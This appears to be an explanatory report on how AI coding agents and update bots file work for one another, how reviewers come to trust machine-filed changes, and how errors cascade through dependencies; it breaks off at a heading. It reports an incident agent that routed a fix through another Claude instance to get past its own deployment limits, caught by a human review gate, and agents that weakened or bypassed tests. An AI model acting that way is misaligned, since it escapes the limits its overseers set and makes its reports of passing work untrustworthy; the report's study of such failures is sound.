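# Reviewer trust and error propagation when AI agents file work for other agents

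## What does it mean for one agent to file work for another?

When a software team changes a program, somebody describes the work, somebody does it, and somebody else inspects the result before it reaches users. Until recently, a person handled each of those steps, with simple bots helping with minor tasks. AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and edit files as well as write text, now do much of the work, and one agent's output increasingly becomes another agent's instructions. Errors matter more in such a chain because each step builds on the previous one. How far they spread depends a good deal on the checks between steps and on whether the people who still approve changes actually read them.

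### How a change reaches users

A team keeps its code in a shared codebase, usually on a hosting site such as GitHub. Work often starts with an issue, a written ticket that describes something to fix or add. The developer who takes it up makes a branch, a separate line of edits that doesn't affect anyone else yet. When the edits are ready, the developer opens a pull request, which proposes adding them to the shared codebase and lets others inspect them first. Its page shows the diff, a listing of every line that the change adds or removes.

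Opening the pull request starts continuous integration (CI), which builds the program with the proposed change and runs the team's automatic tests on it. A failed test normally blocks the change. But CI only catches problems that someone wrote a test for, so most teams also want a review, in which another developer reads the diff, asks for corrections and eventually approves the change. Then someone merges the pull request, accepting it into the shared codebase, and users get the change with the next release.

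Libraries, which are code that other programs use, have one more stage, because a new version affects a project that depends on the library only once that project adopts it. Update bots such as Dependabot, which are rule-based programs, open a pull request in each project to raise the version number.

Real routes can be much longer. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the route that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses for its own coding tool. Before a pull request exists, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the diff without seeing the first one's conversation. After CI, some agents look for bugs and a separate pass looks for security flaws. An open finding from either blocks the merge. A classifier then sorts the change by risk into a tier that requires approval from zero, one or two people. The checks run again on the latest version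 of the codebase just before the merge. Anthropic's employees use the result before the public does, and engineers can switch off or reverse whatever breaks. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, who can be the author.

### Where agents act along the way

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model that runs in a loop towards a goal and has tools for acting on its surroundings. A program sends the model the task. If the reply includes a request to use a tool, for example to open a file or run the tests, the program carries it out (sometimes after asking a person for permission), adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model's reply indicates that the task is complete, but nothing in the loop itself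 compares the finished work with what the requester had in mind. A coding agent is such a system set to plan, write and submit code changes with little or no step-by-step direction.

At Anthropic, agents now work at every stage of software development, from planning to repair. Clinton describes these stages from the security team's point of view in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. A Claude-based tool reads the plan for a new project and assesses its security risk, and teams may approve their own project if the tool rates the risk low enough. Agents write most of the code, and several others, each with a narrow task, review every pull request. When an alarm goes off in the running software, another agent reads the logs, looks for the cause, writes up the incident and in some cases drafts the fix.

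Agents also do the chores between opening a pull request and merging it. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) reports that on the Claude Code team, an agent commonly deals with failed CI, reviewers' comments and conflicts with other people's changes, so the author may come back to a pull request that an agent has already revised once. Anthropic has turned this into a product, and *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) dates its beta launch to the week of 24 November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Ship* page describes one agent that reviews, another that acts on the review and repairs failing checks, and a third that can approve routine changes where the team's written policy allows. This is good evidence that such arrangements exist, but much weaker evidence that they work well, because nearly all of it comes from a company that sells the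 tools.

### Three arrangements

**A bot files for a human.** Dependabot finds a new version of a library and opens a pull request, and a developer decides whether to merge it. The bot follows a fixed rule, so the reviewer knows in advance roughly what the pull request will contain. Most of the uncertainty is about the library's new code, which the pull request may barely show.

**An agent files for a human.** A developer asks for a feature, a coding agent writes it, and the developer or a colleague reviews the result. The diff could contain almost anything, because the agent chose how to implement the feature. But the developer who asked for it is still available to compare the pull request with what they meant.

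One agent files work for another when it writes an issue, review comment or chat message that the other agent acts on as an instruction. A chain of these steps is an agent pipeline, and each point where work passes from one agent or person to the next is a handoff. The receiving agent has the text the previous agent wrote and whatever it can look up, but the person who knows what they wanted may be several handoffs away.

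Clinton reports an unplanned case of this. Anthropic's incident agent had permission only to write documents, post in company chat channels and read the logs of the running software, so it could not deploy a fix. After an upgrade to the underlying model, it used Slack, the company's chat program, to ask another Claude instance that could write code to push the fix. A human review gate, a check that work must pass at a handoff before it moves on, caught the attempt. Clinton concluded that an agent's limits have to cover its access to other agents, and that boundaries should restrict what an agent can access and do rather than rely on the model's instructions. Messages between agents on Slack have since become normal at the company.

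The arrangements also mix within a single pull request. For example, a developer asks a coding agent for a change, a review agent comments on the result, and a repair agent edits the code to satisfy the comment. The pull request may well carry the developer's name, but the repair agent made the last edit at the request of another agent. So it makes more sense to ask who filed for whom at each handoff than to give one answer for a whole project.

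### How much code this involves

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2,830,284 pull requests by coding agents in public GitHub records from January 2024 to 15 April 2026. They counted a pull request only if its text carried an agent's signature, such as the co-author line that Claude Code adds, or if it came from an account that an agent's vendor controls. This rule excluded another 1.7 million candidates, so the true total is probably higher. Nearly all of these were excluded because the only sign of an agent was the branch name, which any user can choose.

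AI products also reviewed 248,641 of those pull requests, or 8.8%. This is the closest the data comes to a count of agents handling one another's work. The dataset covers only AI reviews, so people may have reviewed the same pull requests too. The signatures also identify who wrote a pull request but not who wrote the instruction behind it, so these numbers don't show when one agent filed an issue for another.

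The share is far higher inside some companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Some of the remaining code is auto-generated, so people typed less than a fifth of the total. Clinton adds that an internal agent merges more than half of the company's code. AI labs are unusual customers for their own products, but the share is similar at Honeycomb, which sells software-monitoring tools. Its *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that AI accounted for at least 82.6% of the company's new code by June 2026.

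Volume has grown along with the share. Anthropic (2026) put its merges at around 2,500 a day in May and over 30,000 a day as of September. The September figure looks more like a peak than an average. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes a company chart on which merges ran at about 17,000 a day in early September and reached 30,401 on the 9th. Even 17,000 a day is nearly seven times the May rate, and Anthropic was already calling human code review a bottleneck before the summer's growth.

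### An invented example: the missing audit log

The following case is invented, and it will serve as the running example from here on.

A company runs forty online services that share one library for customer accounts. The library keeps running logs of what the software does, and an operator notices customers' email addresses in them. The operator writes, "stop logging customers' email addresses". The module that keeps these logs also produces the audit log, a record of who viewed or changed each account, which the company would need to investigate a break-in.

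A triage agent, which turns incoming requests into issues, files an operator's request to remove email addresses from the logs as "remove email logging". A coding agent then deletes the whole logging module, including the audit log and the module's own tests. The remaining tests pass, so a review agent passes the pull request. A person sees the passing tests and the review agent's verdict, and approves. After the merge and the release, an update bot opens a pull request in each of the forty services to move it to the new version. The services never call the logging module directly, so nothing in them fails, and all forty get the new version. The email addresses are gone from the logs, as the operator wanted. But the company also no longer has a record of who opens its customers' accounts, and it may not find out until it needs one.

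No single step here is absurd. "Remove email logging" is a fair shortening of the request if one already knows what the request was, and deleting the module does satisfy the issue as written. This makes it tempting to say that somebody should have looked harder. That may be true, but it runs together how likely the error was to get past each handoff and how closely anyone looked there. In the example the two come apart:

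| Handoff | What would have exposed the error | How closely anyone looked |
|---|---|---|
| Request to issue | Comparing the issue with the operator's own sentence | Nobody compared them |
| CI | A test that fails when the audit log stops | Every remaining test ran in full, but none covered the audit log |
| Agent review | Asking why a request about email addresses removes the audit log | The agent relied on the test results |
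| Human approval | Reading the list of deleted files | A glance at the test results and the agent's verdict |
| Update to forty services | Reading what had changed inside the library | Each service's tests ran, and few people read further |

CI was the most thorough check in the chain, but it could not have caught this error. The person barely looked at the change, yet could have caught the error in a minute by noticing which files had disappeared. More attention would not have guaranteed a catch, because a careful reviewer who compared the diff only with the issue could have concluded that the agent did what the issue asked.

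The chance that an error present at a gate passes it unnoticed is the gate's escape probability. For an error to get through several gates it has to escape each in turn, so the overall chance is a product:

P(error gets through) = e₁ × e₂ × … × eₙ

Here e₂ is the probability that an error that escaped the first gate also escapes the second, and each later term is likewise conditional on the error having escaped every earlier gate. The condition matters because what happens at one gate can change how people behave at the next. Suppose a person who reads the diff properly misses an error like the deleted audit log one time in five, and the company adds a review agent before them that misses it half the time. If the person keeps reading as before, and their misses are independent of the agent's, the error gets through with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, half the risk of the person working alone.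 If the agent's approval leads the person to skim, and a skimming reader misses the error four times in five, the probability is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, twice the risk of the person working alone.

Evidence about attention is fairly easy to collect because review pages record comments, approvals and waiting times. The probability that an error escapes review is harder to measure because the records omit errors that nobody noticed. Researchers can wait for failures and trace them back, or insert known errors and count how many pass review. Clinton says Anthropic's security team tries to insert malicious changes to test new AI reviewers, which at first only post comments for a person to approve.

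## What did dependency-update bots show about trust in machine-filed changes?

Developers had years of practice with machine-filed pull requests before coding agents arrived, mostly from update bots. These bots are an easy test of trust because each pull request makes the same kind of small edit for the same reason. Even so, some developers came to merge the requests without reading them, while others came to ignore them. A merge is therefore weak evidence that anyone inspected the change.

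### How an update bot works

A project's manifest is a file that lists the libraries the project uses and the versions it accepts. When a library publishes a new version, the bot's pull request changes the version number in that file, say from 2.3.4 to 2.3.5, and CI tests the project with the new version. If a developer closes the request instead of merging it, the bot doesn't open another for that library until the library's next release.

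By convention, the first number in a library's version goes up when a release may break programs that use the library, the second when it adds features, and the third when it fixes bugs. Library authors don't always follow this, so even a small version change may cause problems. The diff also shows little of the library's new code, so a developer relies mostly on the test result and any experience with earlier updates.

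### Greenkeeper and its two problems

In 2017, Mirhosseini and Parnin, in *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?*, compared 7,470 JavaScript projects on GitHub. Of these, 2,578 received pull requests from Greenkeeper, an early update bot. Another 3,619 displayed a badge that turned red when their libraries fell out of date, and 1,273 used neither. Going by the history of each project's manifest, the Greenkeeper projects upgraded 1.6 times as often as the projects with no tool. The badge projects upgraded 1.4 times as often, which suggests that a good part of the benefit came simply from knowing that a new version existed. (The projects chose their own tools, so keener teams may also explain some of the difference.)

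Yet developers merged only 32% of the Greenkeeper pull requests that had a CI build and 27% of those that didn't, so having a test result made little difference. Failing tests didn't explain the low rate either. Only 24% of the builds failed, so developers left well over half of the passing requests unmerged.

Developers had some reason to be wary. The Greenkeeper projects had 22,063 downgrades and 136,459 upgrades, or about one downgrade for every six upgrades. The downgrades typically came two or three days after the upgrade, and Mirhosseini and Parnin inferred that the new version had often broken something.

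They also surveyed 62 developers and described two problems. Upgrade suspicion is a developer's distrust of later updates, even harmless ones, after one has caused trouble. One respondent who had run into nasty bugs after updating a library asked, "If everything is working now, why would I touch it?" Notification fatigue sets in when a bot sends so many pull requests that developers get annoyed and stop reading them. Library authors made this worse by publishing several versions within minutes to fix their own mistakes, so every project that used the library could get three to five pull requests in a row.

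Both problems lower the acceptance rate, the share of submitted pull requests that developers merge, but they affect scrutiny differently. A suspicious developer may read an update closely before refusing it, whereas a tired one doesn't open it. The 32% figure doesn't show how much each problem contributed, and neither does the survey, because only seven of its 62 respondents answered as Greenkeeper users.

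### Dependabot

GitHub bought Dependabot, a rival bot, in 2019 and built it into its site in June 2020, the month Greenkeeper shut down. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He et al., 2022) examined Dependabot's use in 1,823 projects. Developers there merged 70.13% of the 502,752 update requests that didn't fix a known security flaw. The median merged request was merged in about four hours (0.18 days).

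Dependabot kept projects more current. In 613 JavaScript projects, the average library was 49 days behind its latest version when the project adopted Dependabot and 25 days behind three months later. The gap was already closing before adoption, but it also dropped sharply at adoption, which is harder to attribute to the earlier trend. About three quarters of the 131 developers who answered a survey agreed that its pull requests took little work to review and merge.

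But notification fatigue persisted. Of the 1,823 projects, 206 (11.3%) abandoned Dependabot. Only 27 of them recorded why, and fatigue was the most common reason, with nine mentions. Seven complained that Dependabot couldn't group related updates into one pull request. Most of the 206 kept using automation, with 141 moving to another bot or building a replacement. Many projects that had set up Dependabot later reduced its activity. Of the changes made to the limit on open pull requests more than three months after adoption, 62.5% lowered it.

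### Did trust rise from 32% to 70%?

The samples behind these two acceptance rates are too different to show that trust grew. Mirhosseini and Parnin included any project that had received at least one Greenkeeper request. He et al. wanted projects that actually used Dependabot, so they kept only those that had merged at least ten of its requests. A project that received 200 requests and merged nine would lower the first rate but be excluded from the second.

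A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100 projects receive 50 requests each. Forty projects merge 35 each and the other sixty merge two each, so the overall acceptance rate is about 30%. If a researcher drops every project with fewer than ten merges, the rate rises to 70%, though no project has changed its behaviour. The figures for the two bots therefore aren't evidence that Dependabot earned more trust than Greenkeeper, although it may well have.

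*Bots Don't Mind Waiting, Do They?* (Wyrich, Ghit and colleagues, 2021) compared pull requests from bots and people on GitHub and found that the bots' requests fared worse. Update bots opened the vast majority of the bot requests. These requests waited significantly longer for a response and for a merge, even though they contained fewer changes on average. According to He and colleagues' summary of the study, developers also merged a smaller share of them.

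### What a merge records

Even a perfectly matched comparison would measure only merging, and the survey of Dependabot users by He and colleagues shows why that is a poor measure of inspection. Some developers merge quickly whenever the tests pass and do the update by hand when they don't. One wrote, "I almost never have to look at Dependabot PRs because I have tests". Others treat the pull request only as a notice that a new version exists, then update the libraries themselves, sometimes all at once, and check whether anything broke.

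The first habit produces a high acceptance rate with almost no reading. The second may involve much more care but leaves many requests unmerged, so a project's acceptance rate could easily fall as its scrutiny rises.

*On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests*, by Alfadel, Costa and colleagues, examined what happened to unmerged requests. It covered security updates, which replace a library version that has a known vulnerability, in 2,904 JavaScript projects between 2017 and 2020. Developers merged 65.42% of the 13,003 requests that had reached an outcome, often within a day. Another 2,240 were still open, and counting those as unmerged lowers the rate to about 56%. Developers rarely rejected the rest outright. In 50.8% of the unmerged cases, a newer request had replaced the old one, and in 30.1% the project had already made the update by hand. Failed tests accounted for only 3.2%.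 Newer requests may also have replaced some of Greenkeeper's unmerged ones, since they often arrived in bursts.

A merged bot request isn't always the bot's work alone, either. *Update from Hell* (2026), a test of coding agents on difficult library upgrades, draws its tasks from merged bot requests to which people had added substantial code or test changes. In one, Dependabot proposed moving a project from version 8.1.0 to 10.3.3 of the glob library, but its commit changed only the manifest files. An acceptance rate counts such a request as a success for the bot, although people had to finish the upgrade.

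Alfadel and colleagues also modelled which merged security updates were merged within four days. The strongest predictor was the share of earlier security requests that the project had accepted, followed by whether it had turned on automatic merging. Neither the severity of the vulnerability nor the size of the version change made a significant difference. This pattern could mean that developers had matched their checking to the bot's record, or that they had stopped checking. The result for version changes slightly favours the second explanation, because an increase in the first version number warns that the update may break existing code, and a careful reviewer would presumably take longer over it.

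### The compatibility score

Dependabot's designers did try to give developers something better to go on. Many projects make the same update, so the bot can pool their test results and show each project how the others fared. Rombaut, Cogo and Hassan (2024), in *Leveraging the Crowd for Dependency Management*, describe how it works. For one library, one old version and one new version:

compatibility score = updates that passed CI ÷ updates that CI tested

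An update counts toward the score only if the project's tests were passing beforehand. The pull request shows the score once there are five results, and "unknown" until then.

The bot kept a separate score for every exact pair of versions. Updates from 2.3.3 to 2.3.5 and from 2.3.4 to 2.3.5 counted toward different scores, so even a popular library's results were split across many scores. Rombaut and colleagues found that 83% of the version pairs with any results had fewer than five. A study by He and colleagues counted pull requests instead and found a known score on only 3.4% of them.

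The scores that did appear were hard to use. About three quarters of them were above 90%, and a score of 100% could be based on just five results. If an update breaks one project in five, the chance that five independent projects all pass is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the update would score 100% about a third of the time. An update that passed in 99 projects out of 100 would score slightly lower, despite having much stronger evidence behind it. Also, in 1% of the counted updates, the only checks that ran did not test compatibility (one type just labeled the pull request), and 94% of those updates passed.

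In the data from He and colleagues, developers did merge low-scoring updates less often, accepting 30% of requests with a score below 80% and 80% of those with a perfect score. But an update that fails in many projects will often fail the developer's own tests too, so it isn't clear that the score itself deterred anyone. Using the score alone, a model by Rombaut and colleagues ranked a merged request above an unmerged one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to 78% when they added results from neighbouring versions and the project's own history with Dependabot. The history was the main predictor, much as it had been for the speed of security updates.

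### Noise, and whose job it is to look

Fatigue with bots can also affect how much attention people give to human work. For *Don't Disturb Me*, Wessel, Wiese and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 project maintainers, contributors and bot developers. Noise was the most common problem, raised by twelve of them. They complained of bots that acted too often or at bad moments, and of long automatic comments that interrupted conversations. Some missed important comments from people because there were so many automatic ones. One remembered a project with 30 bots, each commenting on its own schedule. The remedies mostly reduced how many comments people received, for example by turning off a bot's comments or unfollowing the project. Interviews like these can't establish how common the problem is, but they do identify a harm that acceptance rates don't measure.

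Acceptance rates can also hide the fact that few people feel responsible for reviewing a bot's work. *Perception and Acceptance of an Autonomous Refactoring Bot* (2020) describes a much smaller study, in which a bot sent one development team 14 pull requests over 41 days. The bot tidied code and was not meant to change its behaviour. The team accepted ten requests, left four open and rejected none, but only a few people felt responsible for reviewing them. Reviewers knew that the bot could not take the original code's purpose into account, so they mainly checked its changes for logical errors. With one team and 14 requests, the 71% acceptance rate means little. The lack of a clear owner is the more useful finding, because a colleague who files a request will follow it up.

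### Merging without a reader

If a developer merges every update that passes its tests, a program can do the merging. Early versions of Dependabot could merge updates automatically, but GitHub left this option out of the built-in version, arguing that it would let malicious releases spread without a maintainer's supervision. He et al. found that third-party tools had still automatically merged 8.17% of the pull requests in their data, and 19 survey respondents asked for the feature. One conceded that it was somewhat dangerous, but said that it "basically already happens when I merge such PRs".

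That respondent had a point. A person who approves whatever passes CI catches none of the errors that CI missed, so their escape probability for those errors is 1 in the formula for errors that get through several gates. Their approval only adds a name to the change and delays it. The forty services in the audit-log example would be no worse off with automatic merging than with forty developers who work this way.

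A more recent paper, *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026), examined 1,462 of GitHub's most popular projects that used Dependabot between July 2025 and April 2026. About 14% had used GitHub's general auto-merge setting, which merges a pull request once it meets the project's requirements, on at least one Dependabot request. The share of projects with some automatic merging is probably higher, because this figure doesn't include third-party tools. It also doesn't show how many updates were merged automatically, since a single request was enough for a project to count.

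Their main subject was the cooldown, a waiting period before Dependabot proposes a newly published version. Attackers sometimes take over a library author's account and publish a malicious release, as happened to the JavaScript library axios in March 2026. Waiting a few days gives other people and automatic scanners time to spot the malicious release. By the end of April 2026, 135 of the projects had set a cooldown, most often of seven days. The researchers could identify a motive in 92 cases, and security was a motive in 83 of them. GitHub has since made a three-day cooldown the default for ordinary updates, while security updates still arrive immediately.

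Delay therefore helps, provided that somebody else is checking the release in the meantime. Tanaka and colleagues didn't measure how many bad releases the cooldowns kept out, and they don't claim that three days or seven is the right length. A cooldown also works much better against some errors than others. A release that silently drops the audit log contains no malicious code for scanners to find and makes no test fail, so a week's wait might well not reveal the problem.

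### Putting an AI in between

Another response to fatigue is to have an AI read the requests first. *Reducing Alert Fatigue via AI-Assisted Negotiation* (Kula, 2025) proposes an agent that sits between Dependabot and the project's maintainer. The agent would try out the fix, estimate how much code has to change, look at how similar projects responded and learn which alerts the maintainer cares about. It would pass on only the security updates it judged relevant. This is a position paper of about two pages, with no working system or experiment.

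Kula lists trust between the agent and the maintainer as the first obstacle, including how the maintainer could verify that the agent isn't leaving out critical security fixes. This is probably the hardest part of the design. A maintainer who gets too many alerts can see the useless ones and change the settings, but under the proposal, an alert that the agent wrongly held back would look the same as no alert. To catch these mistakes, the maintainer would have to check a sample of the discarded alerts, which would bring back some of the reading the agent was meant to save.

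Some agents repair broken updates rather than filter them. *When Should Dependency Updates Invoke Repair Agents?* (2026) argues against running a repair agent on every update, because each run uses model calls, CI time and the attention of whoever reviews the repair. It looks instead for a lightweight way to identify the pull requests that need an agent before one starts work. Such a filter would face the same difficulty as reviewers, because the bot's pull request may contain little more than a new version number.

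## How does one merged change break software further down the line?

Most programs rely on libraries that rely on other libraries, so a merged change can reach projects whose developers have never heard of the code it touched. Cascading breakage occurs when the change makes one component fail and the failure spreads to whatever depends on that component. This can happen even when nobody is especially careless, because developers decide whether to update mostly from version numbers and test results, which are less reliable than they look.

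### Direct and transitive dependencies

A direct dependency is a library that a project lists in its own manifest. A transitive dependency is one that the project gets only because another library needs it. *Can we trust tests to automate dependency updates?* (Hejderup and Gousios, 2022) examined 521 Java projects, which had a median of 7 direct dependencies and 16 transitive ones.

They give a small example of how a fault spreads. A project calls a function in library B, which calls a function in library A. A new release of A changes its function to return 1 instead of 0. B checks whether that number is above zero, so it now takes a different path and gives the project a different answer. Nobody has edited the project or B, and everything still compiles.

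This kind of indirect breakage is common. *I depended on you and you broke me* (Venturini, Cogo and colleagues, 2023) studied projects in npm, the main public collection of JavaScript libraries, and found that transitive dependencies caused 57.8% of the breaking changes that affected them.

### What a version number promises

Semantic versioning is the convention that only a rise in the first number may break existing programs, which lets a project accept updates in advance. In an npm manifest, "^1.0.0" means any version of a library from 1.0.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0. As Rombaut, Cogo and colleagues (2023) explain in *There's no Such Thing as a Free Lunch*, if the library publishes 1.0.1, the next person to install the project may get it without anyone opening a pull request or editing the manifest.

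A lock file gives some protection by recording the exact version of every library in use, including transitive ones, so a team's developers and CI all install the same code. But npm doesn't publish this file with a library, so the library's users get whatever versions currently fit its accepted ranges. A bad release can then break their copies while the maintainers' copy keeps working.

The promise also depends on what the library's author counts as compatible. *BUMP* (Reyes, Gamage and colleagues, 2024) collects 571 updates that broke the builds of 153 Java projects. In one, a bot proposed moving the biapi project from version 6.18.1 to 6.19.1 of the jasperreports library. Only the middle number rose, so nothing should have broken. But biapi supplied a whole number where the new version required a decimal type, so it no longer compiled.

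### A Jackson upgrade, step by step

*BreakGuard* (Raj, Baudry and Costa, 2026) describes a case from the same collection that is harder to notice than a compile error. The project dropwizard-pac4j used jackson-databind, a Java library that converts a program's data to and from the JSON text format. Jackson-databind depends on another library, jackson-core.

The upgrade moved jackson-databind from version 2.10.5.1 to 2.14.1. Both versions begin with 2, so the version number didn't indicate a breaking change. The functions that the project called hadn't changed, and its code still compiled. But the new jackson-databind needed JacksonFeature, a piece of code missing from the project's copy of jackson-core. Java didn't look for it until the program was running, and the program then crashed whenever it tried to create an ObjectMapper, the object through which it used the library.

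By luck, all 16 of the project's tests created an ObjectMapper, so they passed with the old version and failed with the new one, and CI exposed the problem. If the tests had covered only other parts of the program, the problem would not have appeared until somebody ran it. The quick repair is to go back to the versions that last worked, which a lock file makes possible, as Venturini and colleagues note. A lasting repair has to bring the two Jackson libraries to compatible versions.

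### Why passing tests are weak evidence

A test can miss a bad update because it never runs the affected code or because it doesn't check the result closely enough. Hejderup and Gousios measured both problems. They chose projects with public badges for testing or code quality, listed every call from each project into its libraries, and recorded which calls the tests made. The tests covered 58% of the calls to direct dependencies and 21% of those to transitive ones.

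For 262 of the projects, the researchers then created 1,122,420 artificial faulty updates. Each one changed a small piece of library logic, for example by replacing "greater than" with "not equal to". On average, the projects' tests caught 47% of the faults in direct dependencies and 35% of those in transitive ones.

Even these figures overstate how many faults the tests catch, because the researchers put faults only in library functions that the tests ran. If tests reach 55% of direct calls, the average in this study, and catch 47% of the faults in what they reach, they catch only about a quarter of all direct faults (0.55 × 0.47 ≈ 0.26). This is a rough estimate, and real releases contain other kinds of mistakes too. Results also varied a lot between projects. In a quarter of them, tests caught at least 80% of the direct faults, so some teams have much better reason than others to trust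 a passing result.

The researchers also built a tool that checks updates without running the project. It compares the library's old and new code, then traces whether the project can reach anything that changed. It caught 74% of the direct faults and 64% of the transitive ones, but it also flags harmless tidying of code the project uses.

### When the warning is wrong

People may stop acting on extra warnings if most turn out to be wrong. Greenkeeper, an early update bot, tested new dependency releases within a project's accepted version range and opened an issue when CI failed. Rombaut and colleagues collected 93,196 of these issues from 9,632 projects. In a typical project, these issues made up about half of all issues opened after it started using the bot.

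Developers commented on only 9.3% of the bot's issues, and about one in five of their comments called the issue a false alarm. The bot's follow-up is better evidence. In most cases, it restored the old version and reran the tests. If the update had caused the problem, the tests should then have passed, but they did so only 32% of the time. Most of the other projects probably had a different problem, such as a code-style error, an unreliable test or invalid login details on the CI server.

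It isn't clear that this taught developers to ignore the bot. They closed 82.3% of its issues, compared with 79.8% of other issues, and took about the same time to close both. But closing an issue may mean fixing it or dismissing it. Of the bot's issues that stayed open, 99% showed no sign of a response from a developer.

### Can AI write the missing tests?

Raj and colleagues built BreakGuard to fill gaps in a project's tests. The tool finds every method (a named block of code) in the project that calls a given library and has a language model write tests for each one. It then runs the tests with the old and new versions of the library, and reports a breakage if a test passes with the old version but fails with the new one.

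The researchers tried it on 89 breaking upgrades from the BUMP collection, with 5,790 methods to cover. They tested three models, giving each varying amounts of the surrounding code. The best combination was GPT-4o with the full source of the class containing the method. It detected 27 of the 89 breakages (30.3%), at a median cost of about $0.09 per upgrade. About two thirds of its tests didn't compile. GPT-4o is an old model, and it had one attempt at each test with no chance to correct errors, so a current coding agent would almost certainly produce more usable tests.

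It's less clear that an agent would fix the deeper problem, which is that the tests mostly detected crashes. Of the 3,566 tests that exposed a breakage across all the combinations, only 25 did so by checking a value the program produced. One of the missed upgrades moved SLF4J, a Java logging library, from version 1.7.36 to 2.0.2. The new version didn't recognise the project's existing logging setup and silently discarded every message. The generated test wrote a log message and passed because nothing crashed.

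This closely resembles the invented audit-log case, where a record stops being kept and no test fails. Repeated attempts might not help, because a passing test gives the model nothing to correct. Raj and colleagues argue that the model needs information about what the update changes and how the project depends on it.

The projects' own tests had caught all 89 breakages in the sample, and the researchers kept those tests out of BreakGuard's analysis. The 30.3% therefore doesn't show how many breakages BreakGuard would find that existing tests miss.

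### Can agents repair the upgrade?

*Update from Hell* tested whether coding agents could repair software after a library upgrade broke it. It gave them 203 upgrades that required changes to the project's own code, without telling them what to change. The researchers graded each result with tests the agent hadn't seen. They kept a task only if those tests failed with the upgrade alone, passed with both the upgrade and the original developers' repair, and failed with the repair alone. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by keeping the old library.

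The best of ten combinations of model and agent software, GPT-5.5 in Copilot CLI, completed 100 of the 203 upgrades (49.3%). All ten failed on 65 of the upgrades. These were all difficult upgrades, so the figures don't show how often agents fail at routine ones. The figures are probably also out of date, since the researchers used newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, to classify the failures.

The most common failure was an incomplete change, which appeared in 36.5% of the failed attempts. In one task, a library had switched its ID numbers to a larger number type. Two agents updated the outer layer of the project but left a helper function that converted the numbers back to the old type. In another task, a new database component was supposed to report an error when a sum became too large. Both agents added code to preserve the old behaviour, which undid part of the upgrade they had been asked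 to make.

Running tests didn't reliably prevent such mistakes. The best combination ran tests or a build in 169 of its 203 attempts, and at least 69 of those attempts still failed. Across all ten combinations, agents weakened or bypassed tests in 71 of 1,262 failed attempts. The paper also cites a Spotify report from September 2026 about an automated upgrade that passed the company's checks but failed after deployment and affected users.

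### How many of forty services get the fault?

Suppose the accounts library in the running example releases an update with a fault that would affect all forty services, and each service merges the update automatically if its tests pass. At the detection rate Hejderup and Gousios found for direct dependencies, each service has a 0.53 chance of missing the fault, so on average about 21 services (40 × 0.53) would merge it.

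Now suppose five services update first, and the other 35 wait. If any of the five has a failing test, the company stops the update. All five miss the fault with probability 0.53⁵, or about 0.04, if their tests are independent. The expected number of services with the fault is:

5 × 0.53 + 0.53⁵ × 35 × 0.53 ≈ 3.4

The benefit depends on people taking the failures seriously. If they dismiss half the failures as false alarms, the chance that a given early service stops the update falls from 0.47 to 0.235, and the expected number rises to about 7.5.

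| Arrangement | Services that get a fault in a direct dependency | Services that get a fault in a transitive dependency |
|---|---|---|
| All forty update at once | 21 | 26 |
| Five go first, and any failure stops the rest | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| Five go first, but people dismiss half the failures | 7.5 | 11.9 |
| No service's tests cover the fault | 40 | 40 |

The last row is the audit-log case, where a staged rollout helps only if somebody notices the missing record. Real services probably fall between that row and the others. Teams in one company often copy each other's tests, so if one service's tests miss a fault, the next service's tests are more likely to miss it too.

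### Waiting for somebody else to go first

A company can choose which of its services update first. Public projects mostly can't coordinate this way, so they rely on waiting periods such as Dependabot's cooldown. Tanaka and colleagues trace the idea to Renovate, an update bot that added a delay in 2019. The original concern was stability, because npm lets authors withdraw a release within 72 hours, which could break projects that had already adopted it. Security became the main motive with the newer tools of 2025 and 2026.

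Dependabot allows separate delays for major, minor and patch releases, which raise the first, second or third part of the version number. Tanaka and colleagues found that each of these settings appeared in fewer than 10% of the configurations they examined, while 97.2% set a general delay. A general delay is simpler to manage, but a small bug fix may then wait as long as a major rewrite.

The most obvious drawback of waiting to update is that some security fixes arrive later. Dependabot exempts security updates from the wait, but only if somebody has identified the release as a security fix, so a fix that an author quietly includes in an ordinary release is still delayed. The delays can also add up. If three projects in a chain each accept only exact versions and wait seven days before updating, a fix takes at least three weeks to pass through all three.

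Waiting also works less well if everyone does it. If every project waits seven days, none of them will have tried the release before they all adopt it on day eight. Scanners may have checked it for malicious code by then, but any accidental breakage would reach every project at once.

The bots' pooled test results could fill some of this gap, since Dependabot's compatibility score includes a project's result even if nobody merges the update. But a cooldown delays the pull request, so the test also runs later.

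A bot could instead open the pull request immediately and delay only the merge. That would expose accidental breakage sooner, but CI would run code that nobody had checked. In the axios attack of March 2026, the malicious release added a transitive dependency that installed a remote-control program. A CI server that tested the release early could have been among the first machines infected.

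## What does the acceptance rate of agent pull requests measure?

Coding agents' pull requests vary far more than those of update bots, and their merges are no easier to interpret. Researchers still rely heavily on the acceptance rate because GitHub records the outcome of every public pull request. The rate depends a good deal on where an agent works and who can merge its changes. A high rate can mean that the work was good or that reviewers let bad work through.

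### The AIDev dataset

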